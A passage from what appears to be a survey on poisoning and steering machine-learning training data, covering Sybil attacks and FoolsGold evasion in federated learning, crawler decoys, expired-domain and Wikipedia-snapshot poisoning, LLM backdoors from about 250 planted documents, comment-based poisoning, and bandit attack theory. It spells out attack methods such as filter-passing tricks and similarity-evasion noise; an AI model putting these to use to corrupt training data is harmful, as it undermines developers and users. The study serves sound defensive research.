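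In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), adding 179 fakes to a larger system with 3,400 honest participants lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Adding 378 lowered it by 4.9 points, and adding 850 lowered it by 9.5. The paper priced each fake at one dollar. Combining 366 fakes with 11 hijacked honest devices cost $1,100 and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, so a few real devices made the fakes considerably more damaging.

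*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that many earlier attacks cancelled themselves out because the fake participants pushed in different directions in different rounds. Its attack keeps the direction the same from round to round. The paper's 2025 supplement assumes one fake for every five genuine participants. Lai and colleagues mention a Google keyboard model trained on 1.5 million devices, where that ratio would mean 300,000 fakes.

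An opponent can manage with far fewer fake participants if they are selected more often than chance would allow. In the worked example, the opponent would need about 4,600 fakes alongside the 9,800 honest participants to get 32 of the 100 places by random choice. With false loss reports, 200 might be enough.

Some defences rely on an honest majority in each round. If fakes can get selected by sending false reports, keeping their share of the registered participants small no longer guarantees that majority. Krum, a method that keeps the update most similar to the others, needs at least $2f + 3$ participants in a round to withstand $f$ malicious ones, so with 100 participants it can withstand 48. *FAROS* (2026), a defence against backdoors, assumes that the server selects participants at random and that most of those selected are honest.

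### Can the server keep fakes out?

The name "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur argues that a computer on a network receives only messages from other computers, so it can't see whether two identities belong to the same machine. Without a trusted authority, it can only test this by setting a task that one machine couldn't do for both identities, such as solving two hard puzzles at once or storing two large files.

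This kind of test has two weaknesses. It has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an opponent with 200 times that machine's resources can pose as 200 participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or the opponent can pass it under one name and then reuse the same resources to pass under any number of others.

Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones doesn't keep fakes out. If a newcomer needs three participants to vouch for it, an opponent who gets three fakes accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among participants.

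Douceur was writing about networks with no central server. Federated learning has one, and the server's owner could require a verified account or a cryptographic key built into the phone. Douceur's argument still applies if the owner lets anyone register, and it applies equally to web addresses that one party registers under many names. A hardware key proves only that a device is distinct, so someone with 200 real phones would still pass the check.

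*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certifying that each participant has exactly one identity usually takes a manual or in-person check, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The owner would also have to detect and cancel stolen identities. A cheaper check could still be worthwhile. If it raised the cost of a fake from $1 to $50, the 200 fakes in the worked example would cost $10,000.

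### Comparing the updates

Fung and colleagues instead tried to make extra identities useless. Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on Sybils with the same goal sending more similar updates than honest participants, whose data differ.

FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over all rounds to get a vector $H_i$. It then measures the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

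$$s_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}, \qquad a_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} s_{ij}.$$

A participant whose total closely matches someone else's gets a low $a_i$. FoolsGold reduces the penalty for an honest participant who happens to resemble a Sybil, and divides all the values by the largest, so that at least one participant has a value of 1. The weight of each update is then

$$\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5,$$

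with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and no honest participant has a similarity above 0.2 with anyone. The Sybils start at 0.05 and the honest participants at about 0.8. After the division these become about 0.06 and 1, and the final weights are 0 and 1.

FoolsGold held up well against simple attacks. It prevented one in which 990 Sybils joined ten honest participants. Larger groups of Sybils were easier to detect because they gave FoolsGold more similar updates to compare. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no partners sending similar updates, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a method such as Krum.

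FoolsGold also requires the server to see every individual update. Owners therefore can't combine it with secure aggregation, which many would prefer to use because it protects privacy by revealing only the combined result.

### Making Sybils look different

An opponent who knows about FoolsGold can vary the updates. Suppose two Sybils both want to send the update $a$. One sends $a + z$ and the other $a - z$, where $z$ is random noise. The noise cancels when the server adds the updates, so the model still receives $2a$. If $z$ is at right angles to $a$, the similarity of the two updates is

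$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|z\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|z\|^2},$$

which is zero when $a$ and $z$ have the same length. In the experiment with handwritten digits, this attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the model's parameters. It failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important tenth or less, because the opponent had hidden the noise in parameters that hardly affect the model. Comparing only 1 per cent made honest participants look alike and lowered accuracy.

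In the other method, each Sybil calculates how similar its history of updates is to the others' and sends the harmful update only when the similarity is below a threshold. Otherwise it sends noise. With a threshold of 0.01, the opponent needed at least ten Sybils for every honest participant whose data opposed the attack, whereas an attack on plain averaging needs only a small majority. With a threshold above 0.27, FoolsGold caught the attack. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent with enough Sybils and a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold, but finding the right threshold is hard without knowing how many honest participants there are.

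Guided selection could make this easier. A ratio of ten Sybils per opposing participant is hard to reach when the server chooses at random, but false loss reports would get more Sybils into a round and leave fewer places for honest participants. Oort's limit of about ten turns would also keep each participant's history short, and FoolsGold uses long histories to detect Sybils despite noise.

FoolsGold would fail if fakes filled the whole round, because it assumes that at least one participant is honest and always gives full weight to the participant least like the others, which in that round would be a fake. Fung and colleagues did not include participant selection in their experiments, and Lai and colleagues did not include Sybils in theirs. No known study includes both, so it is unclear how well Oort's cap and FoolsGold would work together.

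## Decoy pages and planted documents for web crawlers

Developers of language models get most of their training text from crawlers, programs that fetch web pages and follow the links on them. An opponent can easily publish a page, as anyone can, but it is harder to get a crawler to fetch that page and the developer to keep it.

### How a page gets into the training data

A crawler fetches pages from a starting list of addresses, adds the links it finds to a queue, and picks its next addresses from the queue. Developers then extract the main text of each page, drop languages they don't want, apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, and remove near-duplicates. Many also run a small classifier that rates the quality of each page, and keep only the pages with high ratings. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that developers often discard over 90 per cent of what a crawler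 collects.

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It supplied 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open training collection, and all the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Common Crawl decides which websites to visit, and how deeply, mainly by their harmonic centrality, which Ostendorff (2026) examines in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. For a website $x$ it is

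$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)},$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the number of links a visitor has to follow to get from website $y$ to $x$. Suppose an opponent sets up 1,000 fake websites that all link to its own. Each is one link away, so they add 1,000 to the score. Now suppose a well-known news site is three links away from 10 million other websites. If the news site links to the opponent's site, those 10 million are at most four links away from it, which adds 2.5 million. One link from a well-connected site can therefore do more than a large number of fake ones.

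This rule does not depend on the text on the page. Ostendorff, who works at the foundation behind Common Crawl, compared 5.65 million websites in a 2024 crawl and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully the crawler had covered a site and how much of its text a quality filter would keep. An opponent therefore gains nothing at this stage by improving the text.

Most crawlers follow fixed rules about links and do not measure what a model is unsure about. The text they collect also needs no annotator, because a language model learns by predicting the next word. Web crawling is therefore only loosely related to active learning. It is most similar when a model scores links or documents and those scores determine what enters the training data.

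### When a model scores the pages

Craw4LLM, Yu and colleagues' crawler, comes closest. In each round it takes the 10,000 best-scoring pages in its queue, follows all their links, scores the linked pages with a quality classifier, and adds them to the queue. In a simulation on 900 million stored pages, the crawler collected 20 million. Yu and colleagues estimate that a crawler that favoured heavily linked pages would need to collect almost five times as many to train an equally good model.

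Craw4LLM collects one page in 45, so planted pages with top scores could be over-selected by a factor of up to 45. The crawler has to find a link to the first planted page, but that page can link to the others. Yu and colleagues found that pages with high scores tend to link to one another, which is why Craw4LLM works, and an opponent could imitate this pattern with a chain of planted pages.

The classifier stays the same throughout the crawl, whereas an active learner's model is retrained. After the first retraining, the active learner mostly stopped selecting the images that Zhi and colleagues had tuned for uncertainty. A page tuned to a fixed classifier would keep its score, and if the classifier is public, the opponent could tune the page on a private copy.

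Ostendorff proposes a method that uses fewer resources by scoring whole websites. The crawler fetches three pages from each site, rates them, and then fully crawls the sites with the best samples. With a small crawl budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. But an opponent who runs a site can see the order of the requests, and could answer the first three with excellent pages and the rest with planted ones. The crawler could counter this by continuing to rate pages as it goes deeper, and the later filters would still check every page.

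Both designs have run only on previously collected pages, and neither study included an opponent. Researchers are also developing search-engine crawlers that rank pages by estimated quality (*Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling*, 2025), so this kind of scoring may become more common.

### Buying expired addresses

An opponent can also change a data set after its owner has chosen what to include. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. If a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how much buying such domains would cost for ten collections.

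For $60 a year, an opponent could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in any of these collections, or about 41,000 of the 408 million listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an opponent could control at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M and 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. Older collections are generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains have expired.

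The attack affects only people who download the images after an opponent buys the expired domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an opponent could have poisoned.

The researchers then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model put the targeted image into the opponent's chosen class 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a filter classify a chosen image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

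This attack replaces an image that the data set's owner had already chosen with a planted one, so it doesn't steer the selection. The planted image doesn't need a high score or have to outrank the rest of the pool.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. Six of the ten collections have since published a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image changes, and the most popular download tool can now check it. But the check also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the other online images had presumably changed harmlessly. Three collections that appeared after the paper's first release came without hashes.

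Text collections such as FineWeb contain the text itself, so buying a domain after the text was collected does not change what people download. The purchase might still help an opponent in the next crawl, because other websites' links to the old domain would keep its harmonic centrality high. Ostendorff found that centrality rankings change little over 15 months.

### Editing just before a snapshot

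Volunteers quickly undo most malicious edits to Wikipedia, but developers train models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and any edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy.

At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order at a steady pace, so the time at which one of them would reach article $i$ was predictable:

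$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ is the time the new copy starts and the other two terms are the article's time and the starting time in the previous copy. If a program reached an article five hours after the last copy began, it would probably do so again. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour.

An opponent has to edit an article shortly before it is copied, so that volunteers don't have time to remove the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would get into the English copy. They called the estimate conservative because an opponent could try the same article more than once, but it ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making thousands of edits. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest rate was 25.3 per cent.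 The researchers calculated these figures from public edit histories and made no edits themselves.

They proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90 per cent of them from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and include any corrections trusted editors made in that time. They informed Wikipedia's researchers, who acknowledged the weakness.

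Wikipedia has also become a much smaller part of the training data. It supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but Graf and colleagues put it at only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. Developers may still give it extra weight because of its quality.

### Decoys for crawlers

Since early 2025, website owners have also set traps for crawlers. Unlike with the honeypots that captured worms, the learner here visits the decoy instead of running it.

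The best-known tool of this kind is Nepenthes, which was covered in Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (January 2025). It generates an endless series of pages that link only to more such pages. Each address always gives the same page, so the site looks like a set of ordinary stored files. According to its maker, quoted in OSnews' *Nepenthes*, the server responds slowly on purpose, and its owner can fill the pages with random text that imitates the word patterns of real writing. The maker told Ars Technica, for *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, that he hoped to raise the cost of training and perhaps damage the models as well.

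*Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a service from Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. When the service detects a crawler that ignores instructions to stay away, it adds invisible links to the customer's pages. The links lead to AI-generated pages on scientific subjects. Cloudflare chose true but irrelevant material because it did not want to spread misinformation. The crawler wastes its effort, and Cloudflare learns to recognise it, since hardly any human visitor would follow four such links in a row. The service was still available in August 2026, according to Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth*.

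Poison Fountain is meant to corrupt models by serving crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied its output together with that of two crawler traps.

In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a fictitious company's website with tens of billions of possible pages and did not try to slow or block crawlers. The site answered a billion requests in five months, the largest published count of visits to a decoy. OpenAI's GPTBot made 151 million of the requests, about a million a day, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot made 63 million. Alibaba's crawler made 248 million and at one point overwhelmed the server.

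Silvers also found that some crawlers fetched more when he spread the pages over many subdomains, such as one for each year of a supposed archive. Seventeen subdomains received between 7.9 and 10.5 million requests each. He suspects crawlers treat every subdomain as a separate website with its own allowance of requests. If so, subdomains work like Sybil identities, and they cost almost nothing to create.

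| Decoy | What the crawler receives | Main aim | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Endless slow pages, sometimes with random text | Waste effort, and perhaps harm models | One page found in FineWeb |
| AI Labyrinth | True but irrelevant pages | Waste effort and identify crawlers | No figures in Cloudflare's announcement |
| Poison Fountain | Plausible text and code with errors | Corrupt models | Output found in Common Crawl |
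| Silvers's fake company | Endless fast pages | Observe crawlers | A billion requests in five months |

A billion requests show that crawlers will put a great deal of effort into fetching worthless pages, but not that any of those pages reached a training set. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three decoy addresses in Common Crawl, a minute share given that a single crawl contains more than a billion pages. They found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a dataset of filtered Common Crawl text.

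As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these decoys changed a trained model. The traps meant to waste effort can work without changing one. Even if a filter throws out every Nepenthes page, the crawler's owner has still used resources to fetch and process them.

### How few documents can implant a backdoor

The small number of decoy pages in the archives is less reassuring because an attack may not need a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used proportionally more text for the larger models, but included 100, 250 or 500 planted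 documents in the training data whatever the model's size.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

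The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. A larger model sees more clean text, which should dilute the attack, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

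Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In related tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

In the experiment, the planted documents also went straight into the training data. An outsider would first have to get them crawled and past the filters, and the experiment did not measure how likely that is. The 564 decoy documents in Common Crawl exceed the 250 needed, but they had not been through any of the quality filters, and nothing suggests that they share a trigger. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to teach a model one particular behaviour.

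### From a posted comment to the training set

Graf and colleagues estimated the missing probability for one route, comments posted under other people's web pages. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl, replaced real comments with short planted questions and answers in their own copies, and ran the pages through the steps used to build Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

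$$P = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

The first number is the share of pages that had comments. The second is the share of planted comments that survived text extraction, and the third is the share of those pages that passed all the filters.

At that rate, an opponent who didn't check pages for comments would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 planted documents into the training set. But an opponent would skip pages without comments. On the remaining pages, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, so around 6,300 comments would be enough.

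The estimate leaves out several obstacles. Many websites require an account, and moderators delete spam. The comment also has to be in place before the crawler's next visit, and the crawler may never return to that page.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But to poison that much, an opponent would have to comment on almost every page in the archive that allows comments. The 6,300 comments are a more realistic threat, if 250 such documents are enough.

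The two results may not combine, because Souly and colleagues got their figure of 250 documents with text that was largely gibberish, while Graf and colleagues measured survival for short, natural-looking comments. A filter would probably remove many of the gibberish documents, and nobody has shown that 250 ordinary comments can implant anything.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing planted comments that argued for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models shifted towards the favoured company. The lowest dose was 0.001 per cent of the training text. For the largest model, that is about 520,000 word fragments, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they used. If 4 per cent of comments survive, an opponent would have to post about 260,000 to reach that dose.

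Later training also removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. After being trained to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 per cent.

Graf and colleagues also considered buying ads to place text on other people's pages, but a typical crawler doesn't capture the text in ads.

### Documents made to pass the filters

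A planted comment has an advantage over a planted page because the filter rates the page as a whole, so a short comment under a good article benefits from the article's quality. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the same kind of page with its natural comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider this difference significant.

The planted comments evaded the filter but did not steer it, since the filter kept them slightly less often than natural ones. If a filter keeps the best tenth of all pages, an opponent whose pages always pass can reach an over-selection of 10, but only with pages designed for that filter. The optimised records of Li and colleagues came close to this limit, though they were made for teaching a model to follow instructions.

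Some filters are easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of the crawler traps' pages that survived filtering from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent. Several widely used filters drop lines without closing punctuation, which is a good way to remove menus and buttons but doesn't test whether the text makes sense.

Poison Fountain's code needed no such change. People who checked it found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of the samples. Yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public filter for code, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. The filter checks the code's form, so it misses these errors in content. To find them, a developer would have to run the code or ask a capable model to review it, which costs far more per document.

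Other planted documents are easy to catch. *Winter Soldier* (2025) altered training text so that a model would learn a secret response that never appeared in the text. This would let the owner of a data set prove that someone had trained on it. A standard quality classifier rated all of the altered documents as low quality. The researchers did not try to disguise them, so the result is only weak evidence that the classifier would catch an opponent who tests documents against it first.

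Another defence is to have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, as some developers do. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the unnatural strings that some attacks rely on, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning of a text.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known alleged attempt to influence language models through mass publication is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. By one widely cited estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and concluded that the volume of articles was influencing their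 answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagree. In their small test of four chatbots, about 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's websites. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly on subjects that reliable sources have not covered.

The two rates are hard to compare because the questions differed. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce misinformation. Such a test can show whether a chatbot can repeat the claims, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would see them.

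An article can reach a chatbot's answer through the training data or through a live web search the chatbot runs while answering. The network's articles have to pass the filters and compete with billions of other documents to affect training, but they only have to rank highly for one question to affect a search. If a search returns ten results and only four reliable pages exist on the subject, the network can fill the other six places without outranking any of the reliable pages.

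A link to one of the network's articles is therefore evidence that the model found the article through search, but only weak evidence that it was trained on it. Repeating the questions with search switched off would be a better test of training, especially if it compared models trained before and after the network began to grow. Even then, a model might have learned the same claim from Russian state media, whose articles the network copies.

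AI companies often use different crawlers for training and search. On Silvers's fake website, OpenAI's training crawler made almost 900 times as many requests as its search crawler, so a site that gets many requests from one crawler can get few from the other.

A company can remove a domain from its search results immediately, and better reporting on neglected subjects would give the chatbot something else to cite. To protect the training data, the company has to remove the articles before the next model learns from them. Near-duplicate removal should already delete many of the copies, although translations would probably get through.

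## What has been proved about steering and resisting it

A theorem holds for every learner and data set that meet its assumptions, while an experiment shows only what one attack did to one learner. But few real systems meet all of a theorem's assumptions. The theorems closest to steered data collection deal with choosing among sources of unknown quality and with finding the boundary between two classes when an opponent supplies some of the examples.

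### Choosing among sources

A bandit algorithm chooses one of several options in each round and observes the reward for that option only. Suppose a data collector fetches one page per round from one of ten websites and gives the page a quality score between 0 and 1, which is the reward. Because it learns nothing about the other nine sites in that round, it has to divide its time between the site that looks best and sites it hasn't tried enough. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always using the best site.

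A popular family of bandit algorithms, called UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the highest total. In UCB1, a simple version for rewards between 0 and 1, option $i$ scores

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average reward so far, $t$ the round and $N_i$ the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The bonus is large for options with few trials.

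Suppose an option's rewards are lower than the best option's by $D$ on average. Its recorded average is very unlikely to be too high by more than one bonus, and the algorithm adds a second bonus. Once two bonuses together are smaller than $D$, the algorithm has almost no reason to try the option again. Over $T$ rounds, this happens when

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{N}} < D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N > \frac{8\ln T}{D^2}.$$

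For a million rounds and a gap of 0.5, the limit is 8 × 13.8 / 0.25, or about 442 trials, and the full bound on the average adds about four more. The algorithm therefore spends, on average, less than 0.05 per cent of its rounds on the worse option.

### Why a few altered rewards are enough

This efficiency helps an opponent who can alter rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an opponent who sees which option the learner chose and what reward it earned, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. They measured an attack by the total size of its changes.

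Suppose the opponent wants the collector to use website A, whose pages score 0.6 on average, instead of website B, whose pages score 0.8. If the opponent lowers B's rewards by 0.7 on average, B appears to score 0.1, which is 0.5 less than A. The collector then tries B about 442 times in a million rounds, so the changes add up to about 310. The opponent could instead raise A's rewards by 0.3, but it would have to do so in nearly every round, and the changes would add up to about 300,000. Making A's rivals look worse takes much less total change because the collector soon stops trying them.

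In practice the opponent doesn't know the true averages. The attack by Jun and colleagues estimates them from the rewards seen so far. Whenever the learner picks a rival, the opponent lowers the reward just enough to push the rival's recorded average below a cautious estimate for the preferred option. With $K$ options, the learner then picks the preferred one in at least

$$T - (K-1)\left(2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T\right)$$

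rounds with high probability, where $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are and $\Delta_0$ is an extra margin that the opponent chooses. For a fixed margin, the total cost grows only in proportion to $\log T$.

In a simulation with two options and 10 million rounds, the learner picked the option the opponent wanted in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it picked that option 156 times. The attack also worked on another standard algorithm, which usually picks the option that looks best and sometimes picks a random one. That learner picked the inferior option 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack.

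An opponent who knows $T$ in advance can do even better by lowering the rivals' rewards more at the start. If it sets $\Delta_0$ to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln T}$, the logarithms in the formula cancel and the learner tries each rival at most 11 times. The total change the opponent makes to the rewards then grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) proves that no attack on UCB can do much better.

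Switching to a different standard algorithm doesn't solve the problem, even if the new one doesn't assume that rewards follow a fixed pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an opponent can steer any algorithm with low regret to a chosen option in almost all rounds, while changing the rewards by a total amount that becomes negligible relative to $T$. This doesn't contradict the algorithms' guarantees, which compare options by the rewards the learner receives, because the attack gives the opponent's option the best recorded rewards.

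An opponent can also steer the learner by altering its choices. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) describes an opponent who leaves the rewards alone but secretly swaps the option the learner selected for another. A crawler attacked this way would request one website, receive a page from a worse one, and record the poor quality under the first site. Against UCB, the amount of manipulation needed again grows logarithmically.

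These opponents have a lot of access. Jun and colleagues point out that large companies often choose options, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate systems, so someone could tamper with the data in between. Someone who only runs a website can't change the scores of rival sites, so they would have to promote their own, and would need good scores in nearly every round to keep the collector there. By the theory's measure this is a large attack, but it takes almost no effort if the source reports its own reward, as participants do under Oort's selection rule.

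### Fake records instead of altered rewards

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker opponent, which can add fake records, such as restaurant reviews from invented customers, but can't change genuine feedback. The fake rewards, which are star ratings in this example, have to stay within the normal range.

The opponent waits until the learner has tried a rival $N$ times and then adds enough of the worst permitted records to lower its average. If $\ell$ is a cautious estimate of the preferred option's average and $r_{\min}$ the lowest permitted reward, it needs about

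$$n = \frac{\hat\mu - \ell}{\ell - r_{\min}}\,N$$

fake records. Suppose a restaurant has 100 genuine ratings that average 0.8, and the target level is 0.5. The opponent needs 60 ratings of zero, because 80 points spread over 160 ratings give an average of 0.5. UCB's bonus grows so slowly with time that it takes exponentially many rounds to make up a fixed gap, so one batch of fake ratings can keep the restaurant out of use for the rest of the run.

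Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on ten films with binary ratings, using real average ratings from the MovieLens collection. The opponent promoted the least popular film, and the learner chose it in 99.68 per cent of a million rounds. When the opponent used the same fake ratings at random times, the learner chose that film in 0.02 per cent of rounds.

Timing matters this much because genuine ratings accumulate quickly. With the settings in the test, the opponent attacked each rival after about 345 genuine selections. A batch of fake ratings large enough to outweigh 345 genuine ones would have little effect on a film that already has 100,000.

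The theorem behind the attack doesn't strictly cover this experiment. With the settings used, its main condition would require the lowest possible rating to be at least 5.7 below the target film's average, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough if it holds at the time of the attack, and their program checked this before adding fake ratings. The experimental result is still valid, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the attack will work on bounded ratings.

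An attack of this kind takes much more effort when the target has a very low average. If the target level in the restaurant example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the opponent would need 700 fake ratings instead of 60. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, studied this case for fake records planted in the history that a bandit algorithm learns from before it goes into use. They prove that when the target is close to the bottom of the scale, any attack on UCB whose total effort is of the lowest possible order must devote a lasting share of that effort to promoting the target. They also give an attack that achieves this order. The advice to lower rivals' ratings, which follows from the 2018 analysis of unlimited changes, is therefore incomplete for real rating scales.

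The 2025 paper also points to a defence. Its attack works because the learner stops collecting genuine feedback on the rivals. If that feedback keeps arriving at a steady rate regardless of the learner's choices, it dilutes the fake records, and the number the opponent needs may grow in proportion to $T$. An owner could do this by giving a fixed share of rounds to randomly chosen sources, much like the random part of a mixed selection rule. But some of those rounds would go to poor sources, so the owner's losses would grow in proportion to $T$ even without an attack.

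### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied how well a learner can do when the opponent's total influence is limited to a budget $C$. Each round uses up an amount equal to the largest change the opponent makes to any option's reward in that round.

Active arm elimination is an algorithm that tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An opponent who corrupts roughly the first $\log T$ rounds can get the best option dropped, and the learner never discovers the mistake because it never tries that option again.

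One remedy is to be slower to drop options. Changes that add up to $C$ can shift the average of $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$. The learner can therefore widen its margin of error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{n},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure it accepts. This protects the best option, but the learner has to know $C$ in advance, and it wastes rounds on caution when there is no opponent.

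The main algorithm in the paper doesn't require knowing the opponent's budget $C$. It runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of the elimination procedure at different speeds. Each round it picks one copy at random, the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. If the budget is 1,000, the tenth copy runs in one round out of 1,024 and encounters only about one unit of corruption on average. Fast copies give quick answers that may be wrong. When a slower copy drops an option, all the faster ones drop it too, so the slow copies gradually correct the mistakes.

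The guarantees are weak in short runs. The table gives the results of the published formulas for two options with a gap of 0.5, a million rounds, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an opponent with a budget of 1,000. The formulas leave some constant factors unstated. These are set to 1 here, so the results are only rough sizes. The learner could lose at most about 500,000.

| Algorithm | Guaranteed limit on loss, no opponent | Guaranteed limit on loss, budget of 1,000 |
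|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | 35 | None |
| Wider margins, budget known | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Many copies, budget unknown | 480 | 1.2 million, so no useful limit |

The last formula becomes useful in longer runs, because it grows only with the square of $\log T$. Over 100 million rounds, it limits the loss to about 2 million out of a possible 50 million. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the guarantee, also without requiring the learner to know the budget.

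Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the opponent makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses $C/2$ on average. Lykouris and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm that performs as well as possible without an opponent can lose an amount proportional to $C$ with one.

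These algorithms greatly increase the budget an opponent needs for long-term steering. An opponent can control ordinary UCB's choices in nearly all of $T$ rounds with a budget of order $\log T$. It needs a budget that grows almost in proportion to $T$ to make a corruption-tolerant learner choose a clearly inferior option in a fixed share of the rounds.

That comparison leaves out a difference in what the opponents see. In the work by Lykouris and colleagues, the opponent knows the probability of each choice but has to commit to its changes before the learner draws one. In the work by Jun and colleagues, the opponent acts after seeing the choice, so it doesn't need to change anything for the options the learner didn't pick. Choosing a copy at random protects the learner partly because the opponent has to act first.

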